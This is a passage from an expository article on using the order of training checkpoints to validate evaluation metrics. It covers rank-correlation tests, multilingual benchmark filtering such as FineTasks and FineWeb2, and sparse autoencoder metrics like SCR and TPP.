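# Using the order of training checkpoints to validate evaluation metrics

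## What does it mean to test a metric against training checkpoints?

A checkpoint-order test checks an evaluation metric for machine-learning models. Researchers save copies of a model at successive points in its training, compute the metric on each copy, and see whether the score rises from the early copies to the late ones. Training is supposed to improve a model, so a sound metric of the model's quality should rise. Researchers mostly use the test for new metrics, which have no list of correct values to compare against. The test needs few resources and no human judges. However, training does not always improve a model, and researchers cannot tell from the score alone when it has failed to.

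### Runs, checkpoints and stages of training

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts a little at every step. A run is one training process from first step to last, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run. Each run in the original Pythia suite, a family of open language models, took 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten between steps 1 and 512, and one for every thousand steps after that. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more runs for each of five model sizes, changing only the seed. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, which in *PolyPythias* are the initial weights and the make-up of each batch of text. Comparing runs with different seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance. Evaluations that involve random choices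 have seeds too.

Outsiders can run the test only when developers publish checkpoints, and some publish many. The Allen Institute for AI saves one at least every 1,000 steps, and *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 for a single model in its OLMo series.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a large and varied corpus. Post-training then shapes its behaviour through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on smaller, narrower datasets. Some developers add a phase between the two that mixes more specialised data, such as code and mathematics, with general data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) calls this phase midtraining. *Olmo 3* (2025) also describes a stage for longer texts before post-training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces the release of checkpoints from every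 major stage of its model's training, including reinforcement learning.

The training stage matters because it changes what "better" means. For pretraining, a natural measure is held-out loss, the model's prediction error on data kept out of training. This separation must be strict; the scoring program in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, will not run if a held-out episode appears in a model's training set. Post-training has goals other than predicting text, and progress towards them can leave held-out loss unchanged or make it worse.

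### The missing ground truth

A metric assigns a number to a model's answers or internal activity to represent an underlying quality that usually nobody can observe, such as reasoning ability or harmlessness. When researchers know the true value of that quality, called the ground truth, they can check how well the metric correlates with it, but they seldom know it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes an acute case. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a few active features, which researchers hope people can interpret. A good one would recover the model's "true features", but no one knows what those are. Ground truth exists only for synthetic activations, which researchers build from known features.

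Researchers can instead compare a new metric with an older one, but this works only if somebody has validated the older one. According to Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, few if any AI benchmarks have been validated, so a new metric that agrees with them may share their errors. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to, and 35.2% compared it with other benchmarks of similar phenomena.

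Checkpoints avoid this problem because training already puts them in order. We only have to assume that the model was better at step 100,000 than at step 10,000, without knowing how good it was at either.

### An inference from two premises

The test relies on two premises. The first is that a model's underlying quality rises during training, and the second is that the metric tracks that quality. Together they imply that the score will rise. The researcher assumes the first premise to test the second, and observes only the trend in the score.

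In practice people tend to run the premises together. Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025), in *FIN-bench-v2*, a suite of Finnish-language benchmarks, reason that effective training should produce a non-decreasing trend in performance scores. Chanin puts it more strongly: a metric whose score systematically declines through training "is responding to something other than quality". That follows only if quality did in fact go up. If it may also have gone down, there are four cases:

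| | Score rises (test passed) | Score falls (test failed) |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality rises** | The metric moves with quality | The metric is at fault |
| **Quality falls** | The metric is at fault, and the test misses it | The metric is right: the model got worse |

The researcher can see whether a metric's scores rose during training, but not whether the model improved. A metric may therefore fail the test because it is flawed or because the model didn't improve. A flawed metric may also pass, if its scores rose while the model got worse. Even when the model and its scores both improved, the two may have little to do with each other.

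In the Pythia runs, for example, accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved most after about step 1,000. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, it then dropped for every model size except the largest of the five, and dropped most for the smallest. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the drop to the models. Small language models are prone to "saturation" late in training, which earlier research traces to a mismatch between the size of their internal representations and the demands of the output layer. A checkpoint-order test would count this drop against an ordinary accuracy score.

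Their measures of gender bias also performed badly, varying a good deal from seed to seed, and here they suspected that the measures had too few test items or poor ones. Both conclusions seem reasonable, but they came from outside knowledge rather than from the curves. In one case it was knowledge about small models, and in the other it was knowledge about the bias benchmarks.

### Putting a number on the trend

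Researchers call the consistency with which a score moves in one direction its monotonicity, and usually express it as Spearman's ρ. Rank the n checkpoints by training step, rank them again by score, and let d be the difference between a checkpoint's two ranks. If no two checkpoints tie,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A value of +1 means the score rises at every checkpoint, −1 means it falls at every checkpoint, and 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated. Kytöniemi and colleagues consider a task reliable if ρ, averaged over several runs, is at least 0.5. They take this threshold from FineTasks, an earlier framework for selecting benchmarks.

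ρ depends only on the order of the scores, not on the size of the gains. *How2Everything* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of how-to instructions, reports scores for two OLMo models at eight pretraining checkpoints each. The score of the model with 7 billion parameters (weights) rises from 0.09 to 10.43 without ever falling, so its ρ is exactly 1. The score of the model with 1 billion rises only from 0.06 to 1.59 and falls once, from 1.51 to 1.49, but its ρ is still 0.98. The two models get nearly the same ρ even though the smaller one still scores close to zero at the end.

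A more serious weakness appears when quality peaks in the middle of a run. Suppose a model improves over the first four of six checkpoints and then gets worse, so that the checkpoints' true quality ranks, from worst (1) to best (6), are 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. A perfect metric would reproduce those ranks.

| Rank by training step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by a perfect metric | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
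| d | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | 4 |
| d² | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

The squares add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 26)/(6 × 35) = 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. Suppose another "metric" ignores the model and returns the number of training steps. Every d is then zero, so ρ = 1.0. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the perfect metric and keep the step counter. A more plausible metric could also pass wrongly if it responds to something that happens to grow with training, such as the length of a model's answers.

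### The idea before language models

Psychologists had the same problem with personality tests seventy years ago. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked what could count as evidence that a test measures an attribute when no outside criterion for that attribute is fully adequate. One of their answers was that two groups should score differently if theory implies that they differ in the attribute. For example, churchgoers and non-churchgoers had scored differently on a scale of attitudes towards the church. Churchgoing is not itself the attitude, but equal scores would have cast serious doubt on the scale. When a metric is tested against training checkpoints, the early and late checkpoints serve as the two groups.

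Cronbach and Meehl, however, wanted only a rough correspondence. Intelligence tests use items that older children answer better, yet an item that correlated .95 with age among elementary-school pupils "would surely be suspect". A ρ of 1.0 with training step might deserve some of the same suspicion. The parallel is loose because they were discussing single items and individual children, whereas a benchmark averages over many items, which reduces noise.

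Another of their answers was change from one occasion to the next, preferably change caused by an experimenter. Training a model is such an intervention. They recalled a distinction about coaching that also applies well here. If coaching improves a pupil's intellectual functioning in school, a test whose scores rise with the coaching is a valid measure of that functioning. But the same rise is evidence against the test if the coaching improves only the pupil's test-taking.

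Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that when a prediction does not come true, "any link in the chain may be wrong". The test may not measure the attribute, the theory behind the prediction may be mistaken, or the experiment may have been a poor one. If a metric's score falls across checkpoints, the corresponding explanations are a bad metric, a false premise 1, or a badly designed comparison, such as one with too few checkpoints or too much noise. The metric's developer will be tempted to blame premise 1. Cronbach and Meehl allowed the theory to be revised, provided that whoever revises it then tests the revision on fresh data. A developer who explains a falling score by saying that the model got worse therefore needs separate evidence that it did.

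Machine learning researchers have used the assumption that later is better as a training signal as well as a check. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Brown, Goo and colleagues used their T-REX algorithm to infer a simulated robot's goal from demonstrations ranked by how late in training the robot had produced them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) objected to other work that assumed a constantly improving learner, because many reinforcement-learning algorithms do not improve steadily and people make mistakes as they learn.

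Zhou and Xu (2020), in *Learning to Compare for Better Training and Evaluation*, built a metric using the assumption that later checkpoints produce better text. They trained a classifier to say which of two machine-written texts is better, and its training data included pairs in which the text from the later checkpoint was labelled "better". Because quality might not rise monotonically, they used only checkpoints at least 10% of the run apart and avoided pairs in which both were close to convergence, where a model may already be overfitting. They then compared the metric with human ratings, a check that a checkpoint-order test alone cannot provide. On dialogue, the metric's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.764 with the checkpoint pairs in the training data and 0.728 without them. Removing the human-labelled examples instead lowered it to 0.602. This suggests that the order of checkpoints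 held some information about quality, but not a lot.

Philosophers of measurement still disagree about what validity is, and the disagreement affects how much a rising curve can prove. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. On that account, an attribute gets its meaning from its relations to other attributes and to observations, and "rises with training" would be one of those relations. Denny Borsboom's later account is stricter. It requires that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in score. A rising curve cannot show this, because training changes so much else about a model at the same time. For Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use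 of the scores, so the same curve can justify one use and not another.

### Neighbouring uses of the same curve

Benchmark designers also plot scores against training steps, but they do so to find tasks that give a usable signal while a model is still small or early in training. For this purpose, it hardly matters why a score fails to rise. The *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition* (2025), a contest to design evaluations for early training, gives zero for the trend part of the mark when the trend is negative, whatever the cause. Kytöniemi and colleagues dropped the Finnish versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after trying them on models with 2.15 billion parameters. The two tests did not help tell these small models apart, though both may measure what they should in a stronger model.

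Developers also use scores along a run to decide which checkpoint to keep. In this case, they already trust the metric and use it to judge the checkpoints. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) compares checkpoints from steps 25 to 125 on a development set and selects step 100, which had the best scores, before using the final evaluation data. But a checkpoint can score highest by chance. *RecurSE* (2026), which studies language models that grade answers against a rubric, warns that taking the highest of many noisy scores along a run inflates the false positive rate.

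Using checkpoint order to validate a metric is hard to reconcile with using that metric to choose a checkpoint from the same run. A team that trusts a metric because it rose through a run, and then uses it to prefer step 100 to step 125, contradicts its own assumption that later checkpoints are better. The model may have improved for most of the run and worsened at the end, but the test gives no reason to trust the metric about that decline, which is the only place where the team's choice depends on the metric being right.

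## How is the test used to choose benchmarks for language models?

Developers of language models use the checkpoint-order test to filter existing benchmarks. They run each benchmark on checkpoints of small models and discard the benchmarks whose scores do not rise as training progresses. The need was greatest for languages other than English. English had well-known benchmarks that most laboratories used, but other languages had few, and many of those were machine translations of doubtful quality.

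### From informal habit to fixed threshold

*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to 2024, when the builders of DCLM and FineWeb, two collections of training text, informally graded evaluation tasks before choosing which to use. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models and datasets, published explicit rules the same year in a blog post, *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages*. The post introduced FineTasks, a set of tasks in nine languages, where a task is one benchmark in one language. The team implemented 185 candidate tasks and trained 49 models of about 1.5 billion parameters each, which it scored at regular intervals during training on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

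Hugging Face kept a task only if its average ρ was at least 0.5. It wanted tasks that a model could learn from its training data, with scores that improved during training, because a score that does not improve early may never improve. A task can meet this requirement without measuring the ability it is named for. Hugging Face also wanted scores that varied little between seeds, beat random guessing and ranked the models in a consistent order. About half the tasks failed, and 96 remained.

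The filter seems able to find real faults. XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, worked in six of the seven languages that had it but not in Chinese. The team tried four Chinese versions before finding a reliable one, which was the only one native speakers had written; the others were machine translations. We would expect this result if bad translation had been flattening the curve, but it is only one case.

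In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) turned these requirements into formulas while building a training corpus that covers more than 1,000 languages. They tested 197 tasks in the same nine languages and kept 84. Each task needed an average ρ of at least 0.5 across models trained on different existing corpora, a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 (except for tasks in which the model writes free text), and a best final score at least three standard deviations above guessing. They also measured how steadily each task ranked the models, but did not select on this because they could not find a reliable threshold. The final list includes at least one exception to the rule on ρ, the Chinese part of AGIEval (a collection of exam questions), which has a value of 0.46.

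### Finnish, Hindi and a trillion-parameter model

In their Finnish suite, Kytöniemi and colleagues combined this threshold with requirements for noise, guessing and ranking. They were stricter than Penedo and colleagues in setting a threshold for steady ranking. They were more lenient with multiple-choice tasks, writing each in several formulations and keeping them all if any one passed. As printed, their guessing requirement cannot reject anything, because it requires a value of at least zero from a formula that never goes below zero.

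Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, chose Hindi benchmarks using the training curves of one model, an early version of their own 0.6-billion-parameter LilMoo. They computed the average change between neighbouring checkpoints, a signal-to-noise ratio and ρ, then kept six of ten benchmarks. They set no fixed threshold, and some of the choices look like judgement calls. They kept MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, on the ground that it reliably tracks improvement, although they describe its curve as erratic and the model never scored five percentage points above guessing on it. LilMoo is part of a wider project, and they say that its methods extend to the Portuguese models Tucano 2 and the Bengali model LilTii.

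Whether MMLU passes the test varies across these suites. In the tests by Penedo and colleagues, one translated version had a ρ of 0.87 in French and 0.68 in Hindi. The Finnish version failed. Question format may explain part of the difference, because Penedo and colleagues had the model rate the full text of each answer, whereas LilMoo was tested on choosing among labelled options, a format that small models learn late. An MMLU pass is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the translation, the question format and the size of the model.

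*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes how Ant Group chose pretraining benchmarks for Ling 2.0, a family of models with up to a trillion parameters. The developers scored each candidate on how stable its results were during training and whether they agreed with performance after post-training. A model fresh from pretraining often cannot follow instructions, so a low score may only mean that the format was too hard. The developers therefore rewrote failing benchmarks with lighter instructions or as fill-in-the-blank questions, rather than simply discarding them.

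For these scores they used Kendall's rank correlation, τ, where others had used Spearman's ρ. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, a framework that the Ling developers adopted to reduce noise, define it for checkpoints as follows. Take every pair of checkpoints, and let P be the number of pairs in which the later one scores higher. With n checkpoints,

τ = 4P / (n(n − 1)) − 1

A τ of 1 means that the later checkpoint scores higher in every pair, and a τ of 0 means that it scores higher in half of them. Using τ instead of ρ does not help with models that peak mid-run. In the earlier example of six checkpoints, a perfect metric scores the later checkpoint higher in 9 of 15 pairs, so its τ is 0.2, close to its ρ of 0.26. The step counter still gets a τ of 1.

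The results of Wang and colleagues also suggest that many benchmarks fail because developers measure them badly. When the team averaged the weights of the four most recent checkpoints and tested the merged model on the same questions, τ rose from 0.237 to 0.745 on RACE, a reading test, and from 0.220 to 0.700 on CMATH, a set of Chinese mathematics problems. A developer who had filtered benchmarks using the scores of individual checkpoints could easily have discarded these two usable ones. Merging did not help on every benchmark, however, and on MMLU τ fell slightly, from 0.248 to 0.200.

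### Choosing the setup as well as the benchmark

A score depends on how developers run a benchmark as well as on its questions. Qian and colleagues give a striking example from Norwegian. They had six models with 2 billion parameters each, alike except for their training corpora, and compared them on the classification tasks of NorEval, a Norwegian benchmark suite, under two setups:

- In setup A, the questions were in cloze form, in which the model rates each answer as a continuation of the question without seeing the other answers. The metric was accuracy.
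- In setup B, the questions were multiple-choice, so the model saw all the answers and rated their letters. The metric was the probability of the correct letter.

The setups also differed in how they adjusted, rescaled and averaged the scores. At the end of training, the two setups ranked the six models in nearly opposite order (τ = −0.6), disagreeing on 12 of the 15 pairs. The model trained on the web corpus MADLAD-400 came first under A and last under B, while two models trained on machine translations from English moved from the bottom to the top. A team deciding whether to train on translated text would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two setups.

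The full study covered 26 models, seven each for Finnish and Spanish and six each for French and Norwegian. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens in its language, and Qian and colleagues evaluated 11 checkpoints of each on a total of 80 tasks across the four languages. They varied eight evaluation choices in every available combination, which gave 1,488 setups for classification and 96 for text generation. Since nobody knows which setup is correct, they graded the setups with three meta-measures, which are numbers that grade an evaluation setup instead of a model.

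Let s(f, t) be the score of model f at checkpoint t, p(f, t) the number of tokens it has seen by then, and F the number of models. The first meta-measure is monotonicity, averaged over the models:

Mono = (1/F) Σ_f ρ(p_f, s_f)

Non-randomness is the gap between the best final score and the score b of a random guesser, in units of noise:

NonRand = (max_f s(f, T) − b) / σ

Here T is a model's last checkpoint, and σ is the standard deviation of a model's last five scores, averaged over the models. Ranking consistency is the average agreement between the rankings of the models at neighbouring checkpoints:

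RankCons = (1/N) Σ_k [ Σ_i τ(π_k,i , π_k,i+1) / (m_k − 1) ]

In this formula, N is the number of windows into which they divide training, m_k is the number of checkpoints in window k, and π_k,i is the ranking of the models at the i-th checkpoint in that window. They ignore the earliest window, where rankings are unstable. For the small models, which all trained on the same number of tokens, this leaves only the second half of training.

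To judge a single choice, they compared pairs of setups that differed only in that choice and counted how often each option did better. The table shows these win rates for the 2-billion-parameter models, averaged over the three meta-measures.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | None or five | Five won 70% |
| Wordings of the prompt | One, the mean of several, or the best of several | A single wording won only 37% |
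| Form of the question | Cloze, multiple-choice, or a hybrid that lists the answers without letters | Cloze won 76% |
| Adjustment of answer probabilities | None, for length, or for how likely the answer is without the question | Length won 55% |
| Metric | Accuracy, probability of the correct answer, or that probability relative to the other answers | Probability of the correct answer won 93% |
| Rescaling of task scores | Four methods, including none | No clear winner |
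| Averaging | Over tasks, or over categories of task | Over tasks won 56% |
| Generating text | Most likely token each time, or random sampling | Sampling won 64% (Norwegian only) |

Accuracy did worst among the metrics because it scores each question as 0 or 1. When a model's probability for the correct answer rises steadily, its score on that question doesn't change until that answer becomes more probable than the others, whereas a metric that uses the probability itself improves from the start.

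The 93% for answer probability needs some caution because the metric ignores the wrong answers. As a model learns Norwegian, it assigns a higher probability to fluent Norwegian, including wrong answers, so the score can rise while the model gets no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The metric also meets the non-randomness criterion easily, because its chance level is zero. The relative version of the metric is just as gradual but compares the correct answer with the alternatives. On an overall scale from 0 to 1, setups with accuracy averaged 0.38, those with the relative version 0.51 and those with plain answer probability 0.77. If gradual scoring explained all of plain answer probability's advantage over accuracy, the last two figures should be closer. The comparison is rough, since Qian and colleagues could test the relative version only in Norwegian.

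They found that taking the best score over several prompt wordings, rather than the mean, inflated the non-randomness meta-measure. The best score gave higher non-randomness in 80% of 672 paired comparisons, but part of this apparent signal came from the arithmetic. The maximum of several varying scores exceeds their mean even for a model that guesses, and the formula uses the chance level for a single prompt. At the first checkpoint, after only 2 billion tokens, the maximum was already 3.0 points above the mean, compared with 5.3 points at the end.

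Some preferences between metrics changed with model size. The team repeated the analysis on checkpoints of three larger models, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more monotone than the alternative metrics in 9% of paired comparisons among the small models and 53% among the larger ones, while answer probability's win rate fell from 92% to 44%. Accuracy can change more once a model scores well above chance. A developer who picks the most monotone metric on small models may therefore pick the wrong one for a large model. Qian and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because it comes from only three larger models, which differ in data and training length.

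They acknowledge that there is no ground truth for which setup is best, and that a setup can do well on all three meta-measures while measuring a narrow capability or missing differences in training data that matter later. They recommend their setups as informative, not as the most valid measures of a model's quality. They weighted the three meta-measures equally, and other weights could favour different setups when the three give conflicting results.

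### The same number as a sign of saturation

A score can also stop rising because the benchmark has become too easy. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses the correlation between checkpoint order and score to detect this. It treats a benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning it can still measure improvement, if scores keep rising to the end of training.

Their method borrows from adaptive exams, in which the next question depends on the answers so far. They first used the results of 102 language models to estimate two numbers for every question j: its difficulty b_j, and its discrimination a_j, which describes how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The probability that a model of ability θ answers correctly is then

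p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ − b_j)))

The program estimates the model's ability, θ, picks the question that is most informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. Weak early checkpoints therefore get easier questions than late ones. The final score is the estimate of θ, not the share of correct answers.

Across six benchmarks and six models with 61 to 94 checkpoints each, this raised the correlation from 0.47 for accuracy on randomly selected questions to 0.76 when each test had ten questions. With 500 questions, the correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.88. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the accuracy of OLMo2-7B fluctuated around the same level for the last 30% of training, while the ability estimate kept rising. Over the whole run, the correlation was 0.91 for accuracy and 0.99 for the ability estimate.

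But Hofmann and colleagues take the absolute value of ρ, which discards its sign. If a model's scores at five checkpoints are 60, 58, 55, 51 and 50, ρ is −1 and its absolute value is 1, so the benchmark counts as perfectly unsaturated, just as it would if the scores had risen from 50 to 60. Discarding the sign also distorts averages. Two runs with ρ = 0.8 and ρ = −0.8 average to 0 with their signs and to 0.8 without them. If the scores at 61 checkpoints are unrelated to the checkpoints' order, the expected absolute value is about 0.1 rather than 0, because positive and negative values no longer cancel.

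The absolute value makes some sense as a measure of responsiveness, because a steady decline also shows that the benchmark can detect change. But it does not fit Hofmann and colleagues' interpretation that more pretraining consistently yields better performance. Most curves on ordinary capability benchmarks probably rise, so ignoring the sign may have changed their averages very little. They tested validity separately, by checking whether a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten questions, their method cut the average error in predicted rank from 20.0 places to 10.1.

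### What the filter leaves out

When developers choose a benchmark because its scores rise during training, its rising scores reflect how it was chosen. They are no longer evidence that the benchmark works or that the model is improving.

How much this matters depends on how researchers then use the benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues chose tasks using models trained on existing corpora, then used those tasks to judge new models trained on their own data. Scores could have failed to rise in the new runs, so a rise there still carried some information. Fatimah and colleagues chose benchmarks using the training curves of LilMoo itself, aiming to compare their models with others more fairly. This gives LilMoo an advantage, because it is more likely to have ended up strong on benchmarks where it improved. But the advantage cannot explain the whole result, because LilMoo also overtook the comparison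 models on an average of all ten benchmarks, including the four the researchers dropped.

A high correlation is less likely to arise by chance when it is averaged over several runs. With 11 checkpoints and scores unrelated to training, a single run reaches a ρ of 0.5 about 6% of the time, and the average over five independent runs does so well under 0.1% of the time. Chance correlations are more likely with real checkpoints, because neighbouring ones share most of what they have learned and their errors can drift together. More runs do not help if a benchmark's scores rise for the wrong reason, because they will rise in every run.

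The filter also removes tasks for abilities that appear late in training. Hugging Face did this on purpose, because many harder tasks, especially in mathematics, stay at the level of guessing for a long time. The team considered them useful but unsuitable for early pretraining. In Finnish, arithmetic was removed, as were the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. FineTasks has no Thai reasoning tasks because all of them were too noisy and too weakly monotone to keep. A developer who uses such a suite to choose training data could pick a corpus that is slightly better for common-sense questions and much worse for mathematics, because the suite doesn't measure the missing abilities.

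Declining abilities are harder to notice, because a falling score looks like a faulty benchmark. One of the benchmarks that Fatimah and colleagues dropped tests whether a model can classify Hindi film reviews as positive, negative or neutral. LilMoo scored more than five points above chance at the first checkpoint they evaluated, and after that its scores correlated negatively with training. The scores also varied a good deal, so noise is a reasonable explanation. But the model may really have become worse at judging sentiment, and a suite without the benchmark cannot show it. A filter that requires ρ ≥ 0.5 rejects consistent declines along with noise, even though a consistent decline is more informative.

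Practitioners have a good reply to much of this. They need to compare training corpora using small, cheap models, not describe everything a model can do. A benchmark on which every small model guesses can't help with that comparison, even if it is valid. Penedo and colleagues claim only an early, readable signal for the benchmarks they select, which they call "early-signal" tasks. Leaving out advanced mathematics is sensible for this purpose, and anyone who cares about it can test it later on a larger model.

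The reply holds only if the corpus that wins early would also win later. Hugging Face acknowledged that nobody can prove this from small runs, and proposed steady ranking as a necessary first condition. Penedo and colleagues measured steadiness but did not require it. On two of the Arabic reading tests they kept, Belebele and SOQAL, scores rose fairly consistently with training (monotonicity ρ of 0.61 and 0.74), but the order of the models kept changing, and the agreement between rankings at consecutive checkpoints was only 0.13 and 0.11. The corpora may have been about equally good, in which case no test could have ranked them steadily. Either way, a high ρ did not make these tests useful for choosing between corpora.

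The reply also fails when people use a suite for more than its original purpose. Hugging Face selected FineTasks using small models and cloze questions, then ranked 35 finished models on the same tasks in multiple-choice form. The selection had not used training curves from that format.

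## What has the test shown about interpretability metrics?

Researchers have used the checkpoint-order test to support new metrics of sparse autoencoder (SAE) quality, because SAEs have no answer key like those that come with language model benchmarks. Two of these metrics, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), passed the test in 2024 but failed it in 2026. Experiments on synthetic data, where researchers know the right answer, cast doubt on both the test and the metrics. In these experiments, TPP rose through training at a setting where it tracked the right answer poorly, and fell at a setting where it tracked the right answer better.

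### Why nobody can grade an SAE directly

Each layer of a language model turns every token of text into a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that most of the studies below use, the list has 2,304 entries. One entry rarely corresponds to one concept. The usual explanation is that the model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and there are more concepts than entries, so the directions have to overlap.

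An SAE is supposed to recover these directions. It maps an activation vector x to a much longer vector z that is mostly zeros, then rebuilds x from z as well as it can:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent, one of the SAE's hidden units, and σ is a function that sets most of them to zero. Each latent has a direction, which is a column of W_dec. The reconstruction x̂ is a constant plus the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Training adjusts the weights to make x̂ close to x while keeping few latents active.

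SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep the number of active latents small. The standard design penalizes latent activity in the training objective. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents for each input, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps k per input on average. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the input reasonably well from its first few thousand latents alone, which pushes general concepts into those latents.

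Reconstruction error and sparsity are easy to measure, but neither is the same as quality. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every activation perfectly and explain nothing. Training for sparsity can also make an SAE harder to interpret. Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". It can use one fewer latent on "short" by leaving the first one off, so the first latent comes to mean "starts with S, except for 'short'". Researchers call this feature absorption.

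### Two metrics that switch latents off

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed SCR and TPP as more direct measures. Both are based on the idea that if an SAE has isolated a concept in a few latents, switching those latents off should remove that concept without affecting others.

SCR tests this on a classifier with a deliberate bias:

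1. Take short biographies labelled by profession and gender, and build a training set that contains only male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations for these texts. Gender and profession always coincide in the training set, so the probe learns some mixture of the two.
3. Train another probe to predict gender alone, and score each latent by its contribution to that probe. The score is (d · p)(ā₁ − ā₀), where d is the latent's direction, p is the probe's direction, and the second bracket is the difference between the latent's average activity on the two genders.
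4. Set the N highest-scoring latents to zero, and test the biased probe on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that this recovers:

SCR = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base and A_abl are the biased probe's accuracy before and after the latents are switched off, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. On the small model Pythia-70M, the best SAE raised accuracy on professor versus nurse from 0.72 to 0.91. If the directly trained probe had reached 0.95, SCR would have been 0.19/0.23, or about 0.83. On Gemma-2-2B the biased probes relied mostly on profession, so the team reversed the task and switched off the profession latents, which raised accuracy on gender from 0.64 to 0.83.

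TPP needs no biased dataset. In the SAEBench version, it starts with biographies from five professions and trains one probe for each. The program finds the N latents that contribute most to the dentist probe, sets them to zero, and records how much accuracy every probe loses. It repeats this for the other professions and computes

TPP = mean loss in the targeted probe − mean loss in the other probes

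If the targeted probes lose 30 percentage points on average and the others lose 5, TPP is 0.25. If all the probes lose 30 points, TPP is 0, because the latents were not specific to any profession.

Both scores depend on N, and nobody knows the right value. An SAE that spreads "dentist" over 40 latents will score badly at N = 10, while at N = 500 the program will probably switch off many latents that have little to do with dentists. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues raised N until the SAEs differed significantly, and called the choice of N an open problem. For SAEBench, a suite of eight metrics that is now standard for SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues computed both scores for N from 5 to 500. They featured N = 20 because a person could inspect that many latents by hand, and warned that the patterns they saw between N = 5 and N = 50 do not hold at N = 500. Chanin, whose 2026 audit of SAEBench produced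 the contrary results, treats N = 10 as the standard setting.

### Three tests with different results

Karvonen and colleagues ran the first test as a sanity check on their own metrics. They trained six TopK and six standard SAEs on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B for 200 million tokens and measured TPP at 0, 1, 10, 31 and 100% of training. TPP rose on average, reaching 80% of its final value after 10% of training for the TopK SAEs and after 31% for the standard SAEs. SCR also rose on average, reaching about 85% of its final value in the first 10% of training.

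The group repeated the exercise for SAEBench. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported in the suite's launch blog post, *SAEBench*, that the metrics "consistently increase on average" through training, and showed SCR at N = 10 on layer 5 as an example. In the later paper, Karvonen and colleagues evaluated TopK and standard SAEs at 0, 5, 15, 50, 150 and 500 million tokens. They wrote, a little more cautiously, that many metrics reach most of their final value by 50 million tokens and improve slowly afterwards.

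Chanin then trained four SAEs for much longer, on 1.5 billion tokens each, and saved 28 checkpoints of each. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka, with k at 50 or 100. For each SAE and each N, the audit fits a straight line to the scores from 100 million tokens onwards. The table gives the slopes for TPP, in score points per billion tokens.

| SAE | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
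| BatchTopK, k = 50 | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, k = 100 | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, k = 50 | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, k = 100 | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

TPP rises on all four SAEs at N = 10 and falls on all four when N is 50 or more. SCR also falls on all four when N is 50 or more, but it does worse than TPP at N = 10, where it falls on both BatchTopK SAEs, with slopes of −0.065 and −0.033.

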